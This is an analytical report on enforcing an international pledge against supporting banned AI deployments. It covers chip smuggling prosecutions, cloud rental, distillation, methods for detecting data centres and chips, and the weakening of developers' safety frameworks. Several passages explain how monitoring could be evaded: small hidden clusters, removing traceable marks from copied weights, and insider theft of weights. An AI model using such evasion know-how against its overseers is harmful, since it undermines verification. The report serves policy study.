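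| Earthmade Computer, California | Over $300 million of servers | Owner arrested in October 2026 |
| Nvidia manager and others, Taiwan | 130 B300 servers | Nine people charged |

Prosecutors have disclosed more about their evidence than about what first raised suspicion. In the Earthmade case, they cite bank records and emails, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). The company's owner, Greg Lui, allegedly ordered 27 servers for $7.6 million, and a packing list showed that they went to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, a co-conspirator allegedly told a Malaysian government official by email that all 27 had gone on to China. If that is true, an official in a transit country was told about the diversion long before the indictment.

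The two largest cases looked suspicious because a company had acquired more chips than its known sites could account for. The middleman in the Supermicro case had nowhere to store or use the quantities it was buying, according to the indictment that Epoch AI quotes. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia's catalogue of Megaspeed's sites listed the equivalent of about 86,000. Chips awaiting installation could account for part of that gap, so it justifies an investigation but doesn't prove smuggling. Monitors could make both comparisons without looking at what any chip was doing.

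When investigators identify a repeat offender, his records can also reveal earlier deals. This is one reason Epoch assumed a higher detection rate for chip smuggling than for drug smuggling.

Charges came slowly, though. The Supermicro indictment dates the $510 million of servers to April and May 2025, and prosecutors brought it in March 2026, ten or eleven months later. Lui shipped servers in 2023 and 2024, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*, a Bloomberg story. His indictment came in late September 2026, at least 21 months after the shipments and possibly more than three years after the earliest ones.

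The true average is probably longer, because the slowest investigations have not yet produced charges. American controls on AI chips were only about four years old in late 2026, so no case could have taken five years.

 

In August 2026, Senators Jon Husted and Mark Warner proposed doubling the five-year limit for bringing export-control cases. They argued in IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* that Chinese technology smuggling often takes longer than that to uncover and prosecute.

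The list of forbidden goods also changed during the investigations. Agents in the Florida case stopped 50 H200 chips, a model that President Trump approved for sale to China in January 2026. Selling them without a licence remained an offence, but other countries have little reason to enforce a ban that one government can loosen at will.

Nvidia called smuggling "a losing proposition" after Lui's arrest. It has a commercial interest in that view, because it lobbies against tighter restrictions on its sales.

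### Two governments and one cloud company

American agencies began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026). Singapore opened its own investigation in February 2025 without being asked. It learned of the American interest only four months later, on 24 June, when US officials came to check on Megaspeed's shipments, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026).

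Singapore then asked the United States for help getting information from Supermicro, which had supplied servers. It repeated the request from September, but the information remained limited, according to Mint's *Big update on NVIDIA-Jensen Huang fiasco* (2026). In February 2026, the police concluded that they did not have enough evidence of an offence by Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive. They gave her a stern warning for playing down her role in the company. Their investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began.

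Malaysia's trade ministry visited data centres that Megaspeed's local affiliate was using. *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (Tan, 2026) reports that the ministry later denied having cleared the company and described the visits as routine. Members of a pledge would need to agree in advance on what such a visit proves, since a company under suspicion will naturally claim that the visit cleared it.

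### Renting chips instead of shipping them

A careful count can reveal that a chip has been smuggled, because it is missing from where it should be. Counting doesn't help with a rented chip, which stays in its rack. The import papers are correct and the data centre is at its declared location, so only the customer's identity is in question. The customer can also leave within minutes, whereas a smuggler has to move tonnes of servers.

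American law was slow to cover chip rental because it regulates exports. BIS did not treat cloud services as exports, and cloud companies had relied on that understanding for nearly twenty years, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to give BIS explicit power over remote access. The bill had not passed the Senate by mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*.

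The November rule reaches rental through the hardware instead. Several provisions go beyond the licence for large rentals:

- Advanced chips now need a licence to enter Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer has an American parent and the seller files monthly reports. Lui's servers needed no licence for their first stop.
- Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Nobody could yet judge the rule's effect in late 2026.
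- A licence is also necessary when someone uses remote access to train or supply models for Chinese companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).
- The repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule also ended a control on exporting model weights, the form of help that a supporter can least easily take back, as The National Law Review notes.

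BIS also claims that renting chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since October 2023. The rule issued that month restricted exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that it never expressly mentioned computing services. Many companies had reasonably concluded that they could rent out chips they were not allowed to sell. These accounts come from law firms, which earn money by advising worried companies, but their surprise at the claim seems fair. If a government decides three years later that an ordinary contract was forbidden assistance, it will struggle to show that the supplier knew this at the time.

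Other measures rely on companies to act voluntarily. A bill that two congressmen introduced in June 2026 would let cloud providers report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Nvidia has reportedly told customers that it will not sell to anyone who rents more than half of their chips to Chinese companies.

Location checks have made less progress in law. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require exported chips to have a way to confirm their location, does not appear to have become law by late November 2026. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, argues that BIS lacks the staff and money to stop smuggling by other means. It cites the estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips but omits the very wide range around it. Law firms' summaries of the November rule mention no such requirement, so officials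 still have to visit sites, as they did at Megaspeed. A location check could reveal that a server had been moved from Malaysia to China, but not that a Chinese company was renting a server in Malaysia.

### Training on a rival's answers

A developer can also gain from a foreign model without obtaining its chips or weights, by sending the model many questions and training its own model on the answers. This is called *distillation*. Companies often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

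Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) accused Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. Anthropic called this "systematic industrial espionage" and said that it, together with smuggled and rented chips, kept Chinese developers close behind American ones. OpenAI and Google have also condemned the practice. All three companies sell models that compete with the Chinese ones, and Anthropic was arguing for tighter limits on its rivals' access to chips.

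The published evidence is thin. Anthropic's post cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation a "back door" for the country's laboratories, and a former ByteDance researcher who described it as a shortcut. These suggest that the practice is common. But the post contains no account records or comparisons of answers that an outsider could check. It also doesn't attribute any particular campaign to a named laboratory, and it quotes no reply from the laboratories.

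Anthropic may have good reason to withhold its records, since they could show future offenders how to avoid detection, but it could let an independent reviewer examine them and publish a finding. Similar answers from two models would be weak proof of copying on their own, because developers train on web pages that contain text from other companies' models.

Anthropic also asks Congress to clarify that these attacks are illegal, which suggests that the law is unsettled. Even so, the American developer would not break a pledge against knowing support, because it supplies the help unknowingly and against its own rules. A pledge that also required developers to take reasonable steps against fraudulent accounts would at least cover their side of the problem.

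### Profit, tolerance or direction

A smuggled shipment may look the same whether a government organised the smuggling, ignored it or knew nothing about it. Evidence about money and officials' behaviour is more likely to distinguish these cases.

| Explanation | The money | What officials do |
|---|---|---|
| Private profit | Resale covers the cost and the risk | Investigate once they learn of it |
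| State tolerance | The same | Receive warnings and take no serious action |
| State direction | A buyer accepts losses, or the funds have no clear source | Pay, give orders or protect the people involved |

Profit can explain much of the known trade. CNAS thought in 2023 that independent entrepreneurs were driving it more than state-backed networks, and the trade has since become lucrative. In one case in Epoch AI's list, about 2,000 chips that the manufacturer priced at $50 million sold for $103 million. Margins like that give smugglers enough reason to act without state direction, so the growth of the trade since 2023 is poor evidence that the Chinese state took it over.

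The Chinese government may still have been a customer. The Los Angeles Times reports that the indictment accuses Lui of selling servers to it, whereas NDTV Profit mentions only buyers in China. Such a sale would make the government a recipient of forbidden help, but it would not show that any state had supplied that help.

The strongest allegations of state direction concern Megaspeed, and they remain unproven. The New York Times reported that American intelligence agencies had determined that Alice Huang was passing information to Beijing. China denies that she is a spy. In November 2026, the US attorney general said the Justice Department had reached no conclusion, and officials reportedly disagreed about the strength of the evidence, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Spy Allegations Involving Alice Huang* (2026). Reuters could not verify the allegations.

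The company's accounts are unusual but don't settle the question either. According to AP, its assets grew about ninetyfold in a year, to almost $3 billion, while its 2024 revenue was $294 million. A secret state backer could explain these figures, but so could ordinary borrowing during a boom in data centres. An investigator would have to find out who provided the money and on what terms. Megaspeed says it follows American export law and has hired a law firm to count its chips.

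It is easy to accuse a government of tolerance but hard to judge from results whether the accusation is true. Singapore's decision not to charge Huang could look from Washington like a favour to a local business, even though Singapore had started its investigation without prompting and an American supplier held part of the evidence it lacked. The email to the Malaysian official, if genuine, would be better evidence of tolerance because it shows what he was told and when. It does not show whether he passed the information on or whether any minister knew.

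Prosecutors in these cases have not accused any government of supplying the chips. If Malaysia, Singapore and the United States had promised only not to give *knowing* support, hundreds of thousands of chips could have reached China without a proven breach by any of them. Members could narrow this gap by agreeing that a government counts as knowing once it receives a written notice with specific evidence, and must then investigate and report back by a fixed date. American officials could have sent Singapore such a notice about Megaspeed months before their visit in June 2025. They may have kept quiet to avoid alerting the company, and a pledge would have to let the accusing government delay a notice for that reason.

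## What can be detected: data centres, chips and the supporter behind them

Before one government can send another a notice about an unsanctioned deployment, somebody has to find the data centre, work out which AI system is running there, and connect it to a supporter. Most of the technical research is about finding data centres, because it grew out of proposals to stop countries from secretly training dangerous models. It has made real progress in finding large sites, but is much less useful for determining what a data centre is running or who is paying for it.

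### How small a data centre can satellites find?

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, asked at what size each detection method stops working. They work for the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, and drew on eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements. They expect that if an agreement restricted ever smaller amounts of computing power, inspectors could still monitor declared chips and track new ones, but could no longer reliably find hidden sites. A facility of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws about 10 megawatts (MW), is still mostly detectable if nobody tries to conceal it. Smaller facilities are much harder to detect.

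Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so cooling equipment is the most visible sign of a data centre.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | How it looks from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Odd on a building this small |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or pad | Like a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
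| 100 | 0.1 MW | A few outdoor air-conditioning units | Like an ordinary shop or office |

A hundred chips fit inside a 12-metre container, and 10,000 need only about 2,000 square metres of floor space. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 per cent of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a small building would stand out.

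Infrared images can also help identify working data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) notes that a working data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips and cooling run continuously. In December 2025, SatVu, a company that sells thermal satellite images, published one of a data centre in Rockdale, Texas (SatVu, 2025). It showed heat from the cooling systems and substations at a resolution of 3.5 metres, and SatVu claims it revealed near-real-time activity inside. But the site belongs to a bitcoin-mining company, and bitcoin mines are among the buildings monitors could most easily mistake for AI data centres.

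#### The test behind the 10-megawatt threshold

The threshold depends heavily on one test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, who built a classifier that judges from satellite images whether a site is a data centre. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). Clymer's notes describe the smallest as a small university cluster.

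Four misses are too few to establish a detection rate. A classifier that recognised half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row about 6 per cent of the time. The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier might start to fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many large sites it recognised or how often it mistook other buildings for data centres. They acknowledge that the threshold rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

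Even a low error rate matters in a search of a whole country. Suppose 100,000 buildings have ordinary chillers and ten of them hide a 1 MW cluster. A method that detected 80 per cent of the clusters and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the other buildings would find 8 clusters and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Inspectors would have to visit roughly 125 buildings for every cluster they found.

#### Electricity, vibration and deliberate hiding

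Electricity records can shorten a list of possible data centres, because most commercial buildings use much less power at night and data centres do not. But smelters, paper mills and large hospitals also run around the clock, as do cryptocurrency mines, of which American officials have identified 137 in the United States alone. A 100-kilowatt data centre has a load similar to that of a business with many refrigerators. An operator can also generate its own electricity, and a government that wants to protect a deployment can tell the utility not to share its records. Power records are most useful when combined with images, because a building that looks ordinary may use far too much electricity for its apparent purpose.

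Drones and aircraft can photograph details a few centimetres across, but they capture only the outside of a building and need permission to fly over it. Seismic sensors can pick up vibration from fans and compressors, even underground. Someone must first place them near a suspected site, so the sensors can confirm a suspicion but are impractical for searching a whole country.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether heat, sound or cameras would reveal computing clusters on the seabed. It says that nobody had seriously investigated how detectable they are, and that it is doubtful anyone could build them large enough to train the most advanced models. This is less reassuring for a pledge on deployment, because running a finished model takes much less hardware than training one.

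Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one at the upper end would be difficult to hide. They describe this part of their analysis as very uncertain. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier example needs 16 chips per copy, so a facility with 100,000 could run more than 6,000 copies.

A hidden cluster could also sit in a secret room inside a declared data centre. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues (2025) suggest checking data centres against their design documents, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do with nuclear plants, which could reveal such a room. They also suggest asking data centre suppliers for records, because a data centre needs many specialised components besides chips.

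### Counting chips instead of buildings

Monitors can also track chips from the factory. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips, and three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. Anyone with access to these companies' production and sales records would know roughly how many chips exist and who first bought them.

Outsiders have managed part of this without the books. Koopmanschap and Barten take the following figures from Epoch AI.

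| Frontier AI chips | Millions | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Total worldwide | 20.2 | 100% |
| Owner identified | 15.7 | 78% |
| In China, owner not identified | 1.12 | 6% |
| Smaller companies and unknown owners | 3.36 | 17% |
| At a site in Epoch's catalogue | About 3 | 15% |

The last row overlaps with the others, and the units are uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten give the figures in chips, but *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives almost the same totals in H100-equivalents. Newer chips count for more than one H100 each, so the number of physical chips may be much lower.

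Naming a chip's owner is much easier than finding the chip. A sales record may show that a large cloud company bought 100,000 processors, but not which of its buildings they went to. To confirm what is at a site, Epoch AI mostly uses satellite images, building permits and company statements. It concentrates on very large sites and, according to 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters*, accepts that it may miss many data centres below 100 MW that together hold a lot of computing power. The 15 per cent therefore measures how much one research group has catalogued. Most of the other 85 per cent is probably in ordinary commercial data centres that nobody has tried to hide.

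Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the 4.5 million chips that have no identified owner. They expect about a million to remain unaccounted for, and they treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

#### Where the 98.5 per cent comes from

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is far more optimistic. It estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips under a joint agreement, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the group's plan.

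The estimate depends on what the two governments do:

- They control the supply of new chips together, so that factories deliver only to licensed customers, with auditors from both countries checking.
- They trace existing chips through the customer records of Nvidia, TSMC and similar companies.
- They move almost all the chips to licensed data centres, which each side can inspect on the other's territory.

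The plan also assumes that American leaders make only good decisions. Other countries behave more realistically and try to cheat when it benefits them.

The gap between 15 and 98.5 per cent therefore mainly reflects different access to information, rather than disagreement about technology. Epoch's catalogue records what outsiders had found in public sources, while the AI Futures Project forecasts what two governments could find with compulsory records and mutual inspection. The detection rate under a pledge without a verification body would fall somewhere between, because members could demand records from their own companies and use their own intelligence services but could not audit one another.

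Customer records are also unreliable when buyers lie. Epoch AI believes smugglers took several hundred thousand H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, and the manufacturer's records for those chips would probably end at a front company. Inspections might find many of the chips, but only where the host government let inspectors in.

Even if the optimistic estimate is right, the remaining 1.5 per cent of today's 20.2 million units would be about 300,000, enough to run almost 19,000 copies of the trillion-parameter model. The AI Futures Project, which focuses mainly on development, calculates that a secret project of this size would take more than a decade to develop AI that rapidly improves itself. That delay doesn't apply to a pledge about deployment, because a banned system that already exists can start work on the hidden chips immediately.

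### What the chips are running

In the invented case, the engineers rent chips at a known address, so a complete map of the world's data centres would show the building but not the deployment.

Satellites are little help beyond this point. Scher and Thiergart think images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds, let alone one AI model from another. Epoch AI, quoted by 404 Media, also warns that even with a perfect analysis of a data centre, "we may still be in the dark about who uses it". For example, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be renting anywhere from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents of computing power from cloud providers. The providers may keep totals, but the paper's author knows of no provider that has shared one with the public or the American government.

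Someone therefore has to inspect the chips or the customer's data inside the data centre. Inspectors could install tamper-proof cameras, measure each server's power use and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work on trusted chips to see whether the results match. As a last resort, they could switch off the chips and check that the chips stay off. All of this needs the data centre's cooperation, and in practice the host government's.

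In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026), who led the work on MIRI's draft agreement, lists 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on research that advances AI. Twelve deal with companies and laboratories that have declared themselves, eight with covert projects, five with the use of declared chips, and three with stopping the spread of models and knowledge. Five of the 28 are not verification in the usual sense, such as public statements by leaders that breaches are a serious offence.

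Two of the ideas for declared chips would transfer directly to a pledge on deployment:

- **Monitoring content.** Software reads what users ask a model and what it answers, and flags forbidden uses. Many AI companies already do this for their own purposes, but they would struggle to prove to an outside inspector that they monitor everything. Users can also disguise what they are doing.
- **Running only approved models.** Each chip would have to prove which model is on it, which is difficult with today's proprietary hardware and software. The closest precedent is the technology that publishers use to stop people from copying films and music, and Scher notes its poor record.

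Both work only on chips that inspectors already monitor. Since running a model takes relatively few chips, he concludes that monitoring content would give high confidence only if it covered virtually every cluster.

Measurements of power and memory use could help distinguish training from running a finished model. They are less promising for telling an approved model from a banned one, because models of similar size perform much the same computations. Inspectors could compare the digital fingerprint of a model's weights with a register, but the fingerprint changes completely if the operator alters a single weight.

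The wording of a pledge determines who has to prove whether an altered model is allowed. If the pledge forbids named systems, an inspector has to show that the altered weights are still the banned model, and experts could argue for months about how much alteration makes a new one. If it forbids anything the authority has not approved, the operator has to produce a matching entry in the register, and any alteration counts against the operator. The second approach would burden honest companies that adjust their models every week, so the authority would probably have to exempt small models or minor changes.

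### Evidence that leads to a government

Even if inspectors find the rejected model on the rented chips, they still have only a trading company's name. The table lists what each source of evidence could show in such a case.

| Source | Data centre | AI system | Supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Yes, if large | No | No |
| Electricity records | Sometimes | No | Only if it pays the bill |
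| Chip sales records | Until the first false resale | No | Sometimes, through the buyer |
| Cloud company's records | Yes | Sometimes | A front company, at least |
| Bank records | Sometimes | No | Often the best documents |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the person knows |
| Spies and intercepted messages | Yes | Yes | Yes, but often unusable in public |

To name the supporter, an accuser therefore depends mostly on people and paperwork.

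#### People who know

Scher ranks whistleblowers first among his mechanisms for detecting covert projects, and expects them and intelligence gathering to be the most effective. The ranking is an informal judgement. He suggests offering whistleblowers anonymous channels, asylum for themselves and their families, and financial rewards. He models the rewards on the American securities regulator's programme, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

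In the invented case, no junior person knows about the whole arrangement. A technician sees the servers and perhaps the customer's name. The engineers know which model they are running. The director of the trading company knows which account the rent comes from, but only a few officials know why. A reward programme aimed at AI researchers would therefore uncover the deployment but not the government supporting it. Rewards would also need funding, since a state that breaks a pledge rarely pays a fine. Members could fund them with part of a deposit that the offender forfeits. However, an official who faces a treason charge at home would probably value asylum more than cash.

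The number of people involved matters as well. If each of *n* people has an independent chance *w* of reporting the operation in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − w)ⁿ.

With *w* at 1 per cent, the chance is about 5 per cent for 5 people, 39 per cent for 50, and 99 per cent for 500. The 1 per cent is invented, and colleagues influence one another, so the real chances would not follow the formula exactly. But it explains why researchers are more confident about some operations than others.

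MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a government training a model on thousands of small clusters, each below the registration limit of 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that the network would need tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians, and says no one could guarantee that every technician would stay silent. Baker and colleagues make a similar point about accomplices. By contrast, a small deployment could need support from only a finance officer, his superior, a company director and two engineers, whom an intelligence service would choose partly for their discretion.

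Interviews could reach people who would never come forward. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have a right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Scher suggests that a researcher's country of origin might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. This makes sense when foreigners suspect a scientist of private wrongdoing. If the suspicion is that the country itself is giving secret support, a neutral third country would be a better choice, because otherwise the witness's own government would be listening.

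Lie detectors do not solve this problem. Scientists have not established that polygraph tests are reliable for screening, although the CIA and the National Security Agency require their staff to take them. Scher thinks even a weak signal could prompt further investigation, which is reasonable as long as nobody treats it as proof.

#### Money, warrants and spies

Financial investigators can look for unusual hiring and for chip rental payments. In the invented case, the bank's file on the paying account should name its owner and show where the money came from. Those records might lead to a second front company rather than a ministry, but each step gives investigators new records. Banks are used to such inquiries, whereas most cloud companies are not.

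A search warrant could give investigators access to files and computers. Scher proposes that an international judge approve the warrant, and that the host country consent to the judge's appointment. He also suggests sting operations, in which investigators pose as a covert project and see who will join it or rent it chips. A sting can catch a careless data centre or a greedy dealer, but it reveals little about a government that is already paying somebody else.

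Members without access to each other's territory would rely mainly on intelligence gathering. Arms control treaties from SALT I to New START expressly allowed each side to monitor the other with its own satellites and sensors, and prohibited interference with them. An AI pledge could easily copy this provision, because it requires no new organisation. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing power unilaterally, which would serve the same purpose.

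Human sources may also become more important. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make technical intelligence collection cheap but will also fill the world with disinformation and noise. An informant with first-hand knowledge would then be worth more than many more intercepted messages. The CIA recruits informants, so it is unsurprising that its journal would publish this argument, but the argument fits the problem of covert support well, because it is easier to forge a bank record than to pass someone off as a finance officer. The article also mentions tools that could help counterintelligence services predict where foreign officers will meet their sources, which may make a real finance officer harder to recruit.

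Scher warns that governments could use many of these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He regards whistleblower programmes as one of the least invasive options, which is another reason to start with them.

### Adding up weak clues

Investigators are likely to have several clues, each with an innocent explanation, and will rarely find direct evidence such as a signed order from a minister. They therefore need to know how much the clues prove together.

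Suppose that monitors are looking at companies that rent AI chips through opaque arrangements, and that 5 per cent of these companies are fronts for governments that support banned deployments. One clue is that somebody other than the customer pays the rent. It appears for 80 per cent of the fronts and 10 per cent of the innocent companies. If a company shows this clue, Bayes' rule gives the chance that it is a front:

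(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30 per cent.

The figure is much lower than the 80 per cent or so that many people would guess, because innocent companies are so numerous that a tenth of them outnumber four-fifths of the fronts.

A second clue with the same error rates might be that the customer's computers connect from a building that belongs to another country's defence ministry. If the two clues are independent, meaning that an innocent company with one is no more likely to have the other, the chance rises to 77 per cent. A third independent clue would raise it to 96 per cent.

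However, clues are often related. Imagine that the second clue is instead a chain of offshore owners. Innocent companies that are secretive for tax reasons tend to have both offshore owners and third-party payments. Suppose that, among companies with the first clue, half of the innocent ones and 90 per cent of the fronts also have the second. The table applies these rates to 2,000 companies, of which 100 are fronts.

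| Second clue | Fronts with both | Innocent companies with both | Chance that a company with both is a front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first | 64 | 19 | 77% |
| Related, as with offshore owners | 72 | 95 | 43% |
| Merely repeats the first | 80 | 190 | 30% |

The last row describes three newspapers that rely on the same leak, or two allied intelligence services that rely on the same informant. In either case, the reports look independent but should count as one source. Members of a pledge should therefore ask where each piece of evidence originally came from before they accuse anyone, though allies may be reluctant to tell each other.

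Failing to find a clue is also evidence. If investigators look for the independent second clue and don't find it, the chance that the company is a front falls from 30 to about 9 per cent. An accuser who presents only the clues that were found will make almost any secretive company look guilty.

The result also depends heavily on the starting figure of 5 per cent. If only one company in a thousand is a front, a single clue raises the chance to less than 1 per cent, and two independent clues raise it to 6 per cent. Searching every customer of every cloud company would mostly produce false accusations. Investigators would do better to begin with a tip, a missing shipment or a suspicious data centre, and use clues like these to test a short list.

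Even in the best row of the table, 19 of the 83 companies with both clues are innocent. That is enough to justify a confidential inquiry but a weak basis for sanctions. Waiting for the second clue also lets more offenders escape, since both clues appear for only 64 per cent of the fronts. But waiting can still strengthen a pledge. If the clues implicated member governments at these rates each year in the earlier repeated game, with δ = 0.9, members who punished after one clue could deter cheating worth up to 3.3 times the pledge's yearly value to a member. Members who waited for two independent clues could deter cheating worth up to 5.2 times that value, because they would rarely punish an honest government.

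### Sixteen chips and a copied model

In the hardest case, which combines all the difficulties described so far, a government copies the weights of a banned model onto a portable drive and gives the drive to a small group with two eight-chip servers.

Koopmanschap and Barten use a ratio of one kilowatt per chip, at which the servers draw about 16 kilowatts. That is a sixth of the power of the smallest facility they considered, which already had no distinctive signature. The servers could fit in the back room of an office. Scher calls clusters of 8 H100s "effectively undetectable" and knows of no method that could reliably find them all. This group needs only twice as many chips. MIRI's draft agreement would not require anyone to declare the servers.

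Several of the methods that work against secret research are also less effective against someone secretly running a finished model. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier research, few enough for intelligence services to watch. Far more engineers are able to run a finished model. A secret training network spread over many sites has to exchange data constantly, so inspectors who find one site may be able to follow the traffic to the others. Copies of a finished model don't need to communicate, so inspectors who seize one pair of servers may learn nothing about where the other copies are.

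The supporter is harder still to identify. A government that pays rent creates a new record every month, but one that hands over a drive containing the model's weights may have no further contact with the group, leaving no later payments to trace. Investigators who find the weights can try to establish whose copy they came from. Developers could help by making tiny, harmless changes to each authorised copy, so that a leaked copy could be traced to its original holder. A careful supporter would try to remove these marks by training the model a little further, or would hand over a copy stolen from someone else.

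Such a deployment is most likely to be detected through its activity. If the system breaks into computers, sells services or opens accounts, other people will have logs that may lead back to the servers, and from there to the group. A system that writes chemistry instructions for the people in the room leaves no such logs. The deployment's small size limits some dangers, but as hardware requirements fall, the same 16 chips will be able to run more capable models.

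The best chance to catch the supporter is probably before the drive holding the model's weights leaves the data centre. *Introducing Plan A* describes licensed data centres that would search people for storage devices and restrict outgoing connections so tightly that copying the weights over the network would take decades. For a one-terabyte model to take twenty years to copy, the limit would have to be about 13 kilobits, or roughly 250 words of plain text, each second. That would be workable for a secure research site but not for a company serving millions of customers. The searches and limits also depend on the people who run the site, and they would be useless if the government in charge of the data centre were the one giving the weights away.

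## Whether AI developers can bind themselves

A government that wants to pass on a model's weights first needs a copy, and the obvious source is the company that trained the model. AI developers could therefore make a non-assistance pledge themselves, with or without governments. The value of such a pledge depends on what the developer still controls and how easily it can abandon the pledge.

When a developer runs a model on computers it owns or rents and customers use it over the internet, the developer can refuse customers, log their requests, or close an account within minutes. Once the developer publishes the weights, or a thief copies them, it can withhold updates and sue, but it cannot switch off copies that others run.

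| Form of help | What the developer can do | How it loses control |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Refuse customers, limit uses, keep logs | A customer hides its identity, resells access or trains a rival model on the answers |
| Weights | Guard every copy | It publishes or sells them, or somebody steals them |
| Staff | Restrict access, forbid outside work | An employee leaves, or secretly works for someone else |

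No developer can promise that its weights will never leak. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores 16 companies on promises they made in 2023. The average score was 53 per cent overall but only 17 per cent for protecting model weights, and 11 companies scored zero on that promise. The scores reflect only what companies had disclosed, so some of the 11 may have good security that they haven't made public.

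A government looking for a secret copy of a model would probably recruit somebody inside the company. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company widened an exception in May 2025 so that its new security standard did not have to stop sophisticated insiders or any insider working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that the weapons risks it had in mind came from large numbers of users. This reasoning makes sense for misuse by the public, but it doesn't address an employee who copies the model for a government. For far more capable models, the policy recommends that the whole industry guard against malicious insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic does not commit to meeting that recommendation on its own.

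A developer can still promise not to hand over weights deliberately. As for theft, it can honestly promise only to guard the weights to a stated standard and report a loss quickly.

### How earlier promises fared

In May 2024, AI companies signed a set of safety commitments at a summit in Seoul, and more had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts twenty signatories and quotes their strongest promise, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below certain thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds. The promise covers only the company's own models, so a signatory could rent out computing time for someone else's banned system without breaking the promise.

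The signatories also promised to publish a safety framework, which explains their thresholds and what they will do when a model reaches one. This is the easiest promise to check. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list by an organisation that evaluates AI models, shows that twelve companies published a framework and six did not. IBM and Samsung published documents of a different kind. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, September 2026) still counted twelve developers with a framework.

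Companies promise rather little in their frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, used 65 criteria to compare all twelve with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. A company that copied the best provision from each of its competitors would have reached 54 per cent, so the immaturity of the science doesn't fully explain the low scores. But the scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company with a vague framework may behave better than one that ignores a precise framework.

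#### Promises that shrink between versions

Companies also rewrite their frameworks. Zhu compared successive versions and checked whether readers could learn of each important change from the company's own account of the revision. In eight revisions that came with an account, companies made 392 important changes. They didn't mention 118 of these (30 per cent), and for another 134 they mentioned only the general type of commitment, without saying what had changed or in which direction.

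Seventy-five per cent of the changes to existing commitments weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The share falls to just under half if the 173 new commitments the companies added are also counted as changes. Zhu also found that companies were less likely to clearly identify a weakening than a strengthening. For example, OpenAI had committed to continue giving outside researchers and governments access to its models. The next version left this to OpenAI's discretion, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned the change.

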